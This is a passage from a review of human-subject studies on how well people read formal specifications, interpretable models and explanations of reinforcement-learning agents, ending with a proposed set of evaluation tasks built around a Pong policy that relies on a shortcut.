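In the 1990s, Rick Vinter and colleagues tested computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language. As Siu and colleagues summarise the results, these readers often fell back on habits from everyday language. They might treat a case as relevant to a rule because it contained the same words, even when the rule did not apply. When a specification referred to things in the real world, they reasoned informally about those things instead of following the logic. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. If the same happens with policies, meaningful names can mislead readers as well as help them, because someone who sees the word "ball"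 may assume that the policy treats the ball as a sensible player would.

In 2014, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer reported that students taking a course about specification did better, though mainly on the easier questions. According to the same summary, the students correctly interpreted 89% of symbols, 79% of logical implications and 63% of incomplete operations.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic (LTL), a simpler relative of STL without numerical time limits. Two of them had attended a talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The team gave translation tasks to students who had taken lectures on LTL and to 29 researchers who had seen it before. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

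| Group | From formula to English | From English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers | 15% | 28% |
| Students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Some of the errors would matter a lot in practice. One formula amounts to "if the red light is on, it will be on three steps later". Because it does not begin with G ("always"), it applies only to the first moment, but several people, including four of the researchers, read it as a rule for all times. Someone who misreads a safety rule this way will believe the agent is protected throughout a run when it is protected only at the start.

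People were also wrong about twice as often when they wrote formulas as when they read them. Repairing a policy involves writing, so other users may find it harder to edit the programs than the INTERPRETER researchers did. But Python's if-else statements are more familiar than temporal logic, and replacing one variable is a smaller task than writing a whole formula.

In another task, people saw a formula and a sequence of states and had to say whether the sequence satisfied the formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that people had more trouble recognising sequences that broke the formula than sequences that satisfied it. Their own experiment showed a similar bias, but the people in this task had training. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) later extended the research to a version of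 the logic for sequences that end.

The same logical content can be easier or harder to read depending on how it is written. Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, built agents that gave logical explanations of their actions in highway driving, emergency triage and the hand game chopsticks. They rewrote the explanations in equivalent forms and measured how quickly, accurately and confidently people understood them. The subject matter, the size of the formula and the use of negation all significantly affected understanding. The formal properties that researchers usually associate with interpretability did not predict it well. This is a further reason to validate proxy measures on people.

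### Asking people to construct examples

If people accept a rule after finding one winning plan, making them look further might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, including Siu, tested this with 55 participants in a second paper, *STL* (2024). The game was similar, but participants chose only between "valid" and "invalid". Each participant judged ten rules, which were longer than before, with 43 to 97 symbols.

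A control group answered directly, while two other groups first had to draw paths on the map. They could call a rule valid only after drawing three paths that obeyed it and won, or invalid only after drawing one that obeyed it and lost. In one of these two groups, the software rejected any path that broke the rule, while the other group received no such feedback.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
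|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The overall average was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three groups did better than chance, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. These scores are not clearly better than the 45% in the earlier study, because guessing gives 50% with two options and gave only 33% in that study. Drawing paths took people about twice as long without a detectable benefit, but each group had only about 15 people after the researchers excluded those who had given up. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the true effect of drawing with feedback could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 16.

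The paths help to explain why the exercise did so little. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to follow. When a rule was invalid, wrong answers came with rule-abiding paths more often than right answers did. A person could draw three winning paths that obeyed the rule, conclude that the rule was valid, and miss a losing path that it also allowed. Another person could correctly answer "invalid" because of a losing path that the rule forbade. Requiring three winning examples may have made matters worse by steering people towards cases where nothing goes wrong.

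One participant instead imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, and asked whether the rule would stop it. If the rule would, they checked whether the robot could still fail to reach its goal in time. This is the right way to look for a fault, because a single bad plan shows that the rule has one. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such plans, or having software find them and show them to the reader.

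This study did not reproduce every earlier result. Accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules, so the bias towards answering "valid" may depend on the game, the answer options or the instructions. Familiarity with formal methods also had no significant effect.

### A transparent model whose mistakes people missed

The participants in these logic studies knew that they were looking for faults, but people who use a model at work are usually focused on another task. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on people in that situation, with 3,800 participants. They estimated the prices of apartments in New York, in most cases with the help of a model that computes a weighted sum. The model had either two inputs or eight, and for each version some participants saw the weights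 while others saw only the predictions. Except for one unusual apartment, all versions made the same predictions, so differences between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

As expected, people were best at predicting the model's output when it had two inputs and they could see the weights. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It ignored how many bathrooms each kind of apartment should have, and the researchers exploited this by inventing a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model's price was far too high because the two extra bathrooms added $700,000, which anyone who saw the weights could have worked out.

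Yet people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. This result held in the first experiment, in the second, where prices were a tenth as high, and in the fourth. It disappeared in the third, in which people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they learned about the model. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, seeing the weights made no significant difference.

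Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. They also considered another explanation for the first two experiments, in which participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own. People who understood the model well may have guessed its inflated price and then stayed close to it. This cannot fully explain the gap, because the gap still appeared in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing.

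The same paper contains a good argument for transparency. The researchers thought of the three-bathroom apartment after seeing in the weights how much an extra bathroom raised the model's predicted price. They point out that this would have been much harder with a model they could not read. So people who were searching for a weak point found the fault in the weights, while participants who were busy pricing apartments tended to miss its consequences. The SCoBots researchers were also searching for faults when they read their Pong tree. An operator who glances at a policy while supervising an agent is closer to the participants.

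### How far these results apply to policies

A specification is harder to check than a policy in one respect, because it can allow thousands of plans and the reader has to consider all of them. If the game involves no chance, a policy that always chooses the same action in the same state produces only one run from a given start. A patient reader could trace that run to the end and see whether the agent wins. People might therefore have scored much better than 45% if Siu and colleagues had shown them policies on the same maps.

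But judging whether a policy is safe means considering all the states it might meet, which brings the difficulty back. If a policy goes wrong in 1% of states, a reader who traces 30 states chosen at random has only a 26% chance of including one of them (1 − 0.99 to the power 30). Checking a few cases and finding nothing wrong is therefore as unreliable here as it was in capture the flag. Reading the policy can do better than sampling states when the fault is visible in the text. The Pong agent's shortcut hardly ever changes its action in normal play, so tracing ordinary states would seldom reveal it, but a reader who understands what the enemy's height means can see that the tree uses it.

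The logic studies also used small grids and opponents that stood still. Participants knew exactly what counted as winning and received rules of at most 97 symbols. A policy for a real robot would be longer, and its reader might have to work out what good behaviour is. These differences suggest that faults in real policies would be harder to find. But professional users would know their own field better than volunteers know an invented game, and that kind of knowledge allowed the SCoBots researchers to make sense of their tree.

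The apartment study is further removed from policies. Its model makes separate predictions that don't affect later ones, while a policy's mistakes can build up until anyone watching notices them. The participants were also members of the public, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that experts or other kinds of model, such as decision trees, could give different results. The effect on attention probably does carry over, since a written policy also gives people something to read when they could be looking at the situation in front of the agent.

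## How people use explanations of what an agent does

Someone who works alongside an agent has to read its policy while doing their own job. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested whether reading the policy is worth the attention it takes. Each participant played Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things from blocks. Their computer-controlled partner could collect wood and stone and make tools, but could not build.

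Two decision trees, each with two levels and four leaves, controlled the partner. One inferred what the human was doing, such as building or chopping wood, and the other used that inference to choose the partner's next task. The researchers wrote both trees by hand, and the second tree changed across the game's five phases. Participants who were shown the trees therefore saw the policy itself rather than a surrogate.

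### Knowing more and building more slowly

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions. One condition showed nothing about the policy, one showed a short status phrase such as "Mine Cobblestone", and one showed the trees with the active branch highlighted. The game stopped every two minutes for multiple-choice questions. This kind of test normally hides the game while people answer, so they have to rely on what they have already taken in.

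The explanations made no significant difference to people's answers about the current state of the game, which they could already see. Both kinds improved answers about how the partner made decisions, the trees more than the phrases. Only the trees significantly improved answers about the future, such as what the partner would do next or what it would do if its inputs were different. This is good evidence for readable policies, because the questions covered more than the action on the screen.

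The second experiment tested whether such knowledge makes a team faster. Thirty people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built an 89-piece house with the partner once under each of the three conditions. Paleja and colleagues had also timed everyone building the house alone. They noticed two clusters in those times and called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

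Novices finished sooner with the status phrases than with no explanation. The trees did not speed them up, and they were significantly slower with the trees than with the phrases. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and also slower when the display included the tree for guessing the human's activity as well as the tree for choosing tasks. So the display that best helped people predict the partner in the first experiment did not help anyone build faster in the second.

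Paleja and colleagues think that reading the trees took more attention than it was worth. They had used a pilot study to make the partner highly cooperative, so experts may already have expected most of what it did. If so, a tree would be more useful with a less predictable partner, which the experiment did not test. However, participants' answers to a standard workload questionnaire after each house did not differ significantly between the conditions, which does not fit so well with the idea of overload. The groups were also small, and the researchers divided people into novices and experts only after seeing the data, so the opposite effects on novices and experts need to be replicated.

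Participants believed they were playing with three different partners, although all three had the same policy. They rated the partner that came with trees as more intelligent than the one without an explanation, felt closer to it, and thought they worked better with it. Experts and novices gave similar ratings, even though their building times had changed in different ways. Choosing the software by asking users which partner they preferred would have given the experts a display that slowed them down.

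### An explanation that people can experiment with

In *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022), Wu, Yan and colleagues found that explanations improved teamwork between people and neural agents. Their system, LangXRL, calculates how an agent's decision would change if the agent had not observed a particular object, then writes sentences about the decision. Users can also edit what the agent has observed and see what it does instead. Compared with a baseline explanation method, LangXRL improved team performance by 25.1% in a driving task and by 16.9% in small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Developers who used it found 20.9% more abnormal behaviours and limitations in their agents.

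Only 14 people took part, seven of them developers, so these percentages are rough. The system combined text with a way to run small experiments, and either could have produced the gains. For example, a developer who suspects that a car is ignoring pedestrians can remove the pedestrian and see whether the car still brakes, without trusting any explanation.

Wu and colleagues first interviewed ten people who regularly use explanation methods in their work on reinforcement learning. One had distilled a game-playing network into a decision tree and found the tree's explanations useless for simple actions, where they amounted to "Unit A attacks because it sees Unit B", and obviously wrong for more sophisticated ones. Surrogates have this weakness in practice because a small tree copies the easy decisions well but fails on the ones a developer most wants to understand.

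Others described successes. A developer of self-driving cars wanted to know why a vehicle kept colliding with others in roundabouts. The explanations showed that the system treated a roundabout as an intersection whose traffic lights it could not find, so the team added a separate module for roundabouts. This developer was investigating a known problem and, like the researchers who found the Pong shortcut, had time to do so, whereas the Minecraft players had to read while building.

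### Rules that people study beforehand

People can avoid this competition for attention by studying the rules first and then acting without them. A much older test of symbolic learning works this way. In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie distinguished three standards for machine learning. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data, and a strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches the result to a person, who must then perform better than someone who studied only the data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends the third standard as a central objective for AI systems that do science.

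A learned decision tree or set of rules meets the second standard as soon as somebody prints it, while the third requires an experiment. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, defined a program's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people can apply it to new cases after a brief study "and without further sight". This is harder than tracing, because readers have to remember the rule. The effect of an explanation is then

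```
effect = accuracy after studying the rules − accuracy after studying only the examples
```

where a different group of people supplies each accuracy. A positive effect means that the rules helped, and a negative one that they did harm.

Muggleton and colleagues tested this with an invented chemistry problem that had the same structure as the relation "grandparent" in a family tree. People could not work out the relation from examples, but they could apply the definition that a computer had learned from such data. This was the first demonstration of Michie's third standard, though it concerned a relation between things rather than a policy for acting.

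A separate experiment studied what makes such programs easy to understand. Seventy-eight students who had taken a course in Prolog, a logic programming language, answered seven questions about each of four family relations. The programs used only the name "p" for each relation, and participants also had to say what the relation was.

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their average score out of 7 | Average score of those who named it wrongly |
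|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who recognised the relation answered more questions correctly. They may have just been better at logic, but in a pilot study some participants wrote down names for the relations before answering the questions, apparently because this made the questions easier. A person who recognises "grandparent" can use what they already know about families instead of following each rule.

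Program length mattered less than one might expect. The great-grandparent program takes eight rules, one for each combination of mothers and fathers, or three if it defines "parent" separately. Using the shorter version made at most a marginal difference to the scores. The ancestor program has only four rules, but its average score, including students who gave no name, was 4.2, compared with 6.2 for great-grandparent. Its definition refers to itself, since an ancestor is either a parent or the parent of an ancestor. The ancestor questions always came last, so tiredness may explain part of the difference.

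### When rules help and when they do harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, applied the test to a game, which brought it much closer to testing a policy. They first used noughts and crosses, in three trials with university students, school pupils and online workers, and found no consistent effect. Many of the adults already knew how to play, and the researchers thought the explanations had overwhelmed the pupils.

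They therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns to claim nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people notice. A learning program called MIPlain produced rules for the player who moves first. The rules use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third cell is empty.

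- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you exactly two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, chosen so that you can use the previous rule once your opponent has blocked it.

The third rule is easier to follow on an ordinary noughts-and-crosses board with the cells numbered 1 to 9, row by row from the top left. In this example, X has cell 1 and O has cell 2.

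1. X takes 4. This makes one pair, and X threatens to complete the left column at 7.
2. O has to block at 7.
3. X takes 5. This makes two pairs, which threaten 6 and 9, and O has none.
4. O can block only one of them, so X wins.

Ninety people took part online. They first chose moves in 15 positions, then practised on nine more and saw the right answers. During practice, one group also received explanations based on the rules, in words and pictures. Finally, everyone chose moves in rotated and mirrored versions of the first 15 positions, without any explanation. The main comparison covers the 58 people whose first scores were close to average, 29 in each group.

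The explanations made no difference when people could win in one move. In positions that took two moves, the group with explanations did significantly better than the group without. In positions that took three, the two groups started level, but the group with explanations got worse after reading them. Explanations of the same kind, from the same learning program, therefore helped the same people with one rule and harmed them with another.

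Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to people learning only part of the rule. In the example above, a player who remembers only "make exactly one pair" might take cell 9 instead of cell 4. This also makes one pair, but when O blocks it at 5, O gets a pair too. X then has to block at 8 and can no longer force a win. A player without the rule might have looked further ahead.

The evidence for both the benefit and the harm comes from this one comparison of 58 people. A second sample, of students, was too small to draw conclusions from, because only two of the nine students compared had played without explanations.

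### The proposed limits on complexity

Ai and colleagues explain these results with a "cognitive window", a range of complexity within which rules help people. The first limit concerns how many possible programs a learner would have to search through to find the right one. They estimate this number as

```
B = m^n × p^((1 + j) × n)
```

where *n* is the number of rules in the program, *m* is the number of templates for a rule, *p* is the number of basic concepts, and *j* is the largest number of conditions in a rule. In the Island Game *m* is 4 and *p* and *j* are both 2, so the formula reduces to 32 to the power *n*. Two rules give 1,024 possible programs, four give about a million, and the seven rules needed to write out the win-in-three strategy give about 34 billion.

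The researchers estimated that the online participants could handle two rules and the students four. The win-in-two strategy stays within both limits and the win-in-three strategy exceeds them, which matches the results. However, they based these estimates on how much of the win-in-three strategy was described in writing by participants in the same experiment, so the match is not an independent test. It is also unclear why the number of possible programs should matter to someone who has been given the right one. The formula makes more sense if people use an explanation as a hint while working out a rule for themselves, rather than simply absorbing it.

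The second limit is how much work it takes to apply the rule. Ai and colleagues count the symbols a person would have to handle while applying it, and compare the total with that for solving the problem using only the rules of the game. Finding one legal move, for example, takes 34 units, since the player has to keep in mind nine cells on both the old board and the new one. The idea of a pair saves work in positions that take more moves to win, because a player can count the pairs on the board instead of imagining every reply. It saves no work in positions that can be won in one move, and the explanations did not help there.

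The second limit suggests that reading a policy's rule can be worthwhile only if using the rule is easier than working out the answer without it. The experts in Paleja and colleagues' study may have been like the players who could win in one move, because they could anticipate their partner without reading its tree.

If a strategy is too long to learn at once, a teacher can divide it into parts. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) applied the same framework to merging and sorting lists, and explanations given in sequence helped people rediscover a standard sorting method.

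In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) then tried to automate the writing of explanations, which experts had previously done by hand. Their learning system produced a logic program for finding a fault in an electrical circuit, and language models turned it into plain English. The program's strategy is to choose the test that comes closest to dividing the possible faults in half. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four provides one bit of information, and a test that separates one from the other seven provides 0.54 bits. Participants scored points according to how much information their chosen test would provide.

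The analysis covered 144 people: 40 learned from practice alone, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 also read short explanations by experts. They were tested on circuits, blocked water pipes and searching an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these tasks. Among the 56 people who had done well at the start, those who read the experts' explanations did clearly better on circuits than the other two groups, but the researchers had not planned this comparison and had divided the participants in several ways.

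Language-model judges had scored the automated explanations higher than the hand-made templates from the earlier experiments on games and sorting. Yet the templates had helped people learn in at least some tasks, and the automated explanations did not. The judges rewarded detail and structure, while the experts' texts were brief and kept to the main rule. This is direct evidence against using a language model's rating of an explanation as a proxy for what people learn from it.

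### Telling what an agent was trained to do

People who judge an agent often need to know what it is trying to achieve. Many studies of explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) instead ask participants to predict the agent's next action. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples Madumal and colleagues' work on causal explanations and Alabdulkarim and Riedl's on "experiential" ones. But an agent learns to maximise its reward over a whole game, and one action may fit several goals. When Ms. Pac-Man turns left, she could be heading for a dot or running from a ghost.

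Towers and colleagues trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards.

- The first earned a point for every dot it ate.
- The second earned a point for every energy pill, and for every ghost it ate while a pill had turned the ghosts blue and edible.
- The third earned half a point for every step it stayed alive.
- The fourth lost half a point for every step it stayed alive, so it learned to die quickly.

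They then showed 100 people a position from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Each person answered four such questions for each of four kinds of explanation, so there were 400 answers per kind. Guessing would give 25%. The kinds of explanation were:

- a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training
- a chart and text with the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps
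- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a saliency map

People answered 53.0% of the questions correctly with the videos, 34.9% with the expected rewards, 28.7% with the next action and 22.5% with the saliency maps. With the videos, 44 people got at least three of their four answers right, while about five would do so by guessing. With each of the other explanations, between five and nine people did.

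The result for expected rewards overstates how well people understood the agents. They recognised the agent that was trying to die in 50.5% of cases but were close to guessing on the other three goals. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so they could identify it from a minus sign without understanding anything else. The participants had found a shortcut that would fail if another agent also had negative rewards.

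When the explanations were sentences about the next action, participants were correct 46.5% of the time for the agent that tried to survive. More than half of the apparent improvement over guessing could come from a preference for the answer "survive", which participants chose in 36% of their answers to this kind of explanation, whatever the right answer was. Someone who chose it at random that often would be right about 36% of the time when it was correct.

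Saliency maps misled people, since the most common answer was wrong for each of the four agents. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assumed an agent would look at what they would look at if they had its goal. Someone who sees a map that highlights dots may conclude that the agent's goal is to eat them, but the network may be using the dots for something else.

The best explanation was close to just watching the agent, and the study had no group that watched ordinary play without an explanation method. It also didn't test written policies. A written policy might do better on the hardest cases, because its rules can distinguish goals that lead to similar behaviour. For example, an agent that hunts ghosts and one whose goal is to die both run towards ghosts, but the hunter's policy should contain a test for whether the ghost is blue. Readers would still have to notice that test and understand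 why it matters.

### Confident and wrong

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. The table shows how often they chose one of the top two ratings, "confident" or "very confident", and how often those answers were right. The last two columns are calculated from the study's published counts.

| Explanation | All answers correct | Answers given with confidence | Correct among those |
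|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% |

People were somewhat more confident with the videos, which was justified. But they were confident in more than half of their answers about the next action, and those answers were hardly better than guesses. The 48 answers given with the highest confidence were right only 20.8% of the time. With the videos, more confident answers tended to be more accurate, so confidence is some indication of accuracy when the explanation is informative.

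After each set of questions, participants rated how well the explanation helped them understand the agent's goal. The videos scored 3.56 out of 5 and the next-action sentences 3.50, although the videos led to nearly twice as many correct answers. The expected rewards scored lowest, at 3.01, even though participants who saw them had the second-highest accuracy. Because a plain sentence about the next action is easy to follow, people may have thought they understood the agent when they had only understood the sentence.

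In the driving study, the format people preferred was similarly not the one that helped them, and in the temporal-logic study, people were almost as confident in wrong judgments as in right ones. Towers and colleagues cite two more experiments with agents trained on different rewards. Septon and colleagues asked people to choose the better of two agents, and Huber and colleagues asked them to pick out the two sources of reward that mattered most to an agent. According to Towers and colleagues, people in both experiments did poorly but were highly confident.

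Ratings can still show whether people would be willing to use an explanation, and a method that everyone dislikes will not help people who can choose not to use it. But the Minecraft ratings rose even for the experts whom the explanations slowed down, and the Ms. Pac-Man ratings were nearly the same for a useful explanation as for one that left people guessing.

Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the survey or the explanations confusing, and that four questions per explanation is a small number. The agents were also sometimes bad at achieving their own goals, which would make those goals harder to recognise. Better instructions and stronger agents might raise accuracy and reduce overconfidence, although confusion alone probably would not make people more confident.

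### Expecting agents to make sense

Towers and colleagues included the agent that tried to die because they wanted to see whether people could recognise behaviour that makes no sense for a human player. People often misread it. When they saw its videos, 45 answers out of 100 were right, but 28 were that it hunted ghosts and 21 were that it was trying to survive. When they saw its saliency maps, the most common answer was that it was trying to eat dots. People seem to look for a sensible purpose first, so they can mistake a faulty agent's behaviour for sensible play.

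The practitioners Wu and colleagues interviewed look for faults by watching for decisions that seem irrational, but one said it was hard to tell whether such a decision was a mistake or was correct and too sophisticated to recognise. An agent that plays better than its developers will make many correct moves that seem irrational to them. People's expectations about sensible play can therefore lead them to excuse a fault, or to report one where the agent is right.

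A policy that uses familiar concepts encourages such expectations even without an explanation. In *One Policy, Infinite NPCs*, Hong (2026) trained a single neural policy to control many non-player characters (NPCs) in a life-simulation game. A short text describes each character's personality and occupation, and the policy should act accordingly. To test whether people could recognise the personalities from the behaviour, Hong showed 30 people lists of a character's actions, each with two descriptions, and asked which description the policy had received.

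They chose correctly in 612 of 900 judgments, or 68%, where guessing would give 50%. The average covers very different results for the 30 lists:

| Share of people who chose correctly | Number of lists |
|---|---|
| At least 80% | 15 |
| 70–79% | 2 |
| 40–69% | 8 |
| Below 40% | 5 |

On five lists, most people chose the wrong description. Chance can explain only some of these results. If all 30 people guessed, fewer than 40% would choose correctly on about one list in ten, so even if people had guessed on all 13 lists in the bottom two rows, we would expect only one or two scores that low. On the rest of the five, the actions probably suggested the wrong personality to most readers.

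Hong thinks the lists left out too much, such as where a character was and who else was nearby, and plans to show more detailed records. This could help, but readers' idea of a personality would still differ from what the policy learned from its training rewards, which gave characters extra for actions that Hong had matched to their traits. A reader who expects an introvert to stay at home will misread an introverted character whose training favoured a different habit, however detailed the record is.

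The published interval for the 68%, from 64.9% to 71.0%, was calculated as if the 900 judgments were independent, but they come from only 30 lists, whose scores vary widely. If those scores have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, as the table roughly implies, the average for a new set of 30 lists could plausibly fall between 59% and 77%. Hong's survey form also recorded only the totals for each list, so nobody can tell whether a few people were good at the task or everyone was moderately good.

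## What participants should be asked to do

Researchers who study how people understand agents have asked participants to do very different tasks, from working out one action on paper to building a house with the agent. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compare such tasks and argue for *objective* measures, which score what people do with an explanation instead of what they think of it. They group the measures by purpose into debugging, where a developer or investigator wants to know why an agent acts as it does, and teaming, where a person has to work with the agent.

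The seven tasks in this section run roughly from the weakest evidence of understanding to the strongest. All of them use one policy for Pong, in which "opponent" is the height of the opponent's paddle:

```
if opponent − paddle > 4:          move up
else if opponent − paddle < −4:    move down
else:                              stay
```

This is the three-line policy from the first section with the shortcut identified in the SCoBots paper, so it plays well only while the opponent follows the ball. Suppose a participant, Ana, knows Pong and studies the policy for a few minutes. She concludes that the agent follows the ball and that the opponent's vertical position is only a detail of how it does so.

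| Task | What Ana sees | What she answers | Score without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tracing | The policy and the heights | Up, down or stay | 33% |
| 2. Prediction from memory | A scene from the game | Up, down or stay | 33%, or far more for someone who knows Pong |
| 3. Counterfactual question | A state, the agent's action and four possible changes | The change that would alter the action | 25% |
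| 4. Altered environment | A description of a change to the game | Whether the agent will return the ball | 50% |
| 5. Fault detection | Several policies, half with a planted fault | "Sound" or "faulty", with a reason | A sensitivity of 0 |
| 6. Repair | A faulty policy in an editor | A changed policy | Whatever random edits achieve |
| 7. Reliance | The game in progress | Leave the agent in control or take over | The points won by never switching |

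For the first four tasks, the score is the share of correct answers. To compare tasks with different chance levels, researchers can rescale this share as (share correct − chance) / (1 − chance). An accuracy of 80% then becomes 0.70 in the tracing task and 0.60 in the altered-environment task.

### Tracing and prediction from memory

Ana, a participant, sees the opponent at 60 and the paddle at 48. She subtracts, gets 12 and answers "up". She traces every state correctly. The chance level of 33% holds only if each action is correct equally often. If the paddle stays still in 60% of the test states, someone who always answers "stay" will score 60%.

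Researchers can also ask people to check an action instead of working it out. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), participants either made a recommendation to satisfy an invented alien's preferences or judged whether a given recommendation was right. Checking is closer to an auditor's work, but it raises the accuracy expected from guessing to 50%.

Ana's perfect score shows only that she can follow the rule. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) compares this kind of success to the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book.

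In prediction from memory, the researchers take the policy away and show Ana a scene from the game. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, developed a careful version of this test for classifiers of film reviews and incomes. Their 32 participants, all students, went through four steps:

1. They studied 16 examples with the classifier's answers.
2. They predicted its answers to new cases without looking back.
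3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the same new cases again.

The explained examples were different from the test cases, so no explanation could reveal an answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) similarly compares two rounds of predictions to test language models' explanations of their own behaviour.

Hase and Bansal also chose the test cases so that the classifier was wrong in half of them. Otherwise participants could have predicted a good classifier's output by working out the right answer themselves. The same problem arises with agents, because someone who has never seen the policy can predict a competent player's moves by asking what they would do in its place. A fair test therefore needs states in which the agent does something a sensible player would not.

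Such states are almost impossible to find in normal Pong. With the paddle at 48, the ball at 54 and the opponent at 51, an agent that follows the ball would move up, while this one stays. But nobody can judge a three-pixel difference from a picture of the screen. Ana will therefore get nearly every scene right, even though her idea of the policy is wrong.

A low score can also be misleading. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said it was hard to remember what they had learned, so a person who fails this task may have understood the policy and then forgotten it.

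Researchers can ask participants about an agent's next action, its current sub-goal or its overall goal. Gyevnar and Towers consider next-action questions easy to check but of limited use for agents that take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal. Questions about the overall goal, like those in the Ms. Pac-Man study, require several agents trained on different rewards. For sub-goals, such as "cross the nearest bridge", Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish which one the agent is truly pursuing, so researchers may have to label the states by hand. Some symbolic policies avoid this problem. For example, the Seaquest program by Emunds and colleagues names the skill it selects, so researchers can use that name as the correct answer.

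### Questions about what would change the action

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed giving people an input and the model's output and asking what must change to produce a different output. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024), this became a multiple-choice question in which each option is a specific change to the input. For Pong, Ana could see a state with the opponent at 60, the ball at 62 and the paddle at 48, learn that the agent moves up, and choose the change that would make it stay:

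- The ball drops by 12.
- The opponent drops by 10.
- The opponent rises by 10.
- The agent's paddle drops by 10.

The right answer is that the opponent drops by 10, because the difference is then 2. If Ana can see the policy, she only has to trace it four times to find the answer. If the researchers have taken it away, she will probably choose the ball. The wrong options should include changes that someone with a plausible misunderstanding would pick, so that researchers can tell from the errors what people believe.

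An open question is harder to answer correctly by guessing. Researchers can ask Ana for the smallest change in the opponent's height that would make the agent stay, then score how far her answer is from the correct one, 8 pixels. Gyevnar and Towers warn that finding the smallest change can take a lot of computation, but for this policy it takes one subtraction.

Hase and Bansal showed people an edited input and asked them to predict the model's answer. Half of the edits left the answer unchanged, so participants could not succeed by always expecting a change. One of their explanation methods, which shows the most similar case the model has learned, raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points on these questions but lowered it by 2.6 points on ordinary predictions. The margins of error were about 9 and 10 points, so the contrast could be due to chance. Still, the result is a reason not to assume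 that an explanation that helps with one kind of question will help with the other.

Ana can answer correctly without knowing which changes can happen. In normal play, the opponent will not drop by 10 pixels while the ball stays where it is. A person could learn to answer these questions well without ever asking what would happen in a game where the opponent did not move with the ball.

### An altered environment

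In the next task, the researchers ask that question directly. They tell Ana that the opponent will now stop moving after each return, and ask whether the agent will return the next shot. She says yes because she believes the agent follows the ball. Suppose the opponent hits the ball at a height of 80 and stops there. The agent's paddle moves to within 4 pixels of 80 and waits, but the ball arrives at 30, so the agent misses.

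The researchers then tell Ana that the ball will be invisible to the agent. She expects the agent to fail, but it plays as well as before because its policy never used the ball and the opponent still follows the ball. Ana has now predicted the effects of both changes incorrectly, even though she traced every state correctly.

A study needs harmless changes as well as harmful ones, because otherwise a participant who assumes that any change will break the agent would get every question right. The researchers should also run the agent in each altered game to establish the correct answer, because their own reading of the policy could be wrong. The standard Atari set-up includes some randomness, so they need many runs. If the agent misses in, say, 70% of runs, the researchers can ask participants for a probability or replace the question with one that has a clearer outcome.

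This is good evidence that a person knows what the agent depends on, but the researchers give Ana a hint when they tell her that the opponent will stop moving, because that directs her attention to the input that matters. An auditor would have to think of that test without help.

### Telling sound agents from faulty ones

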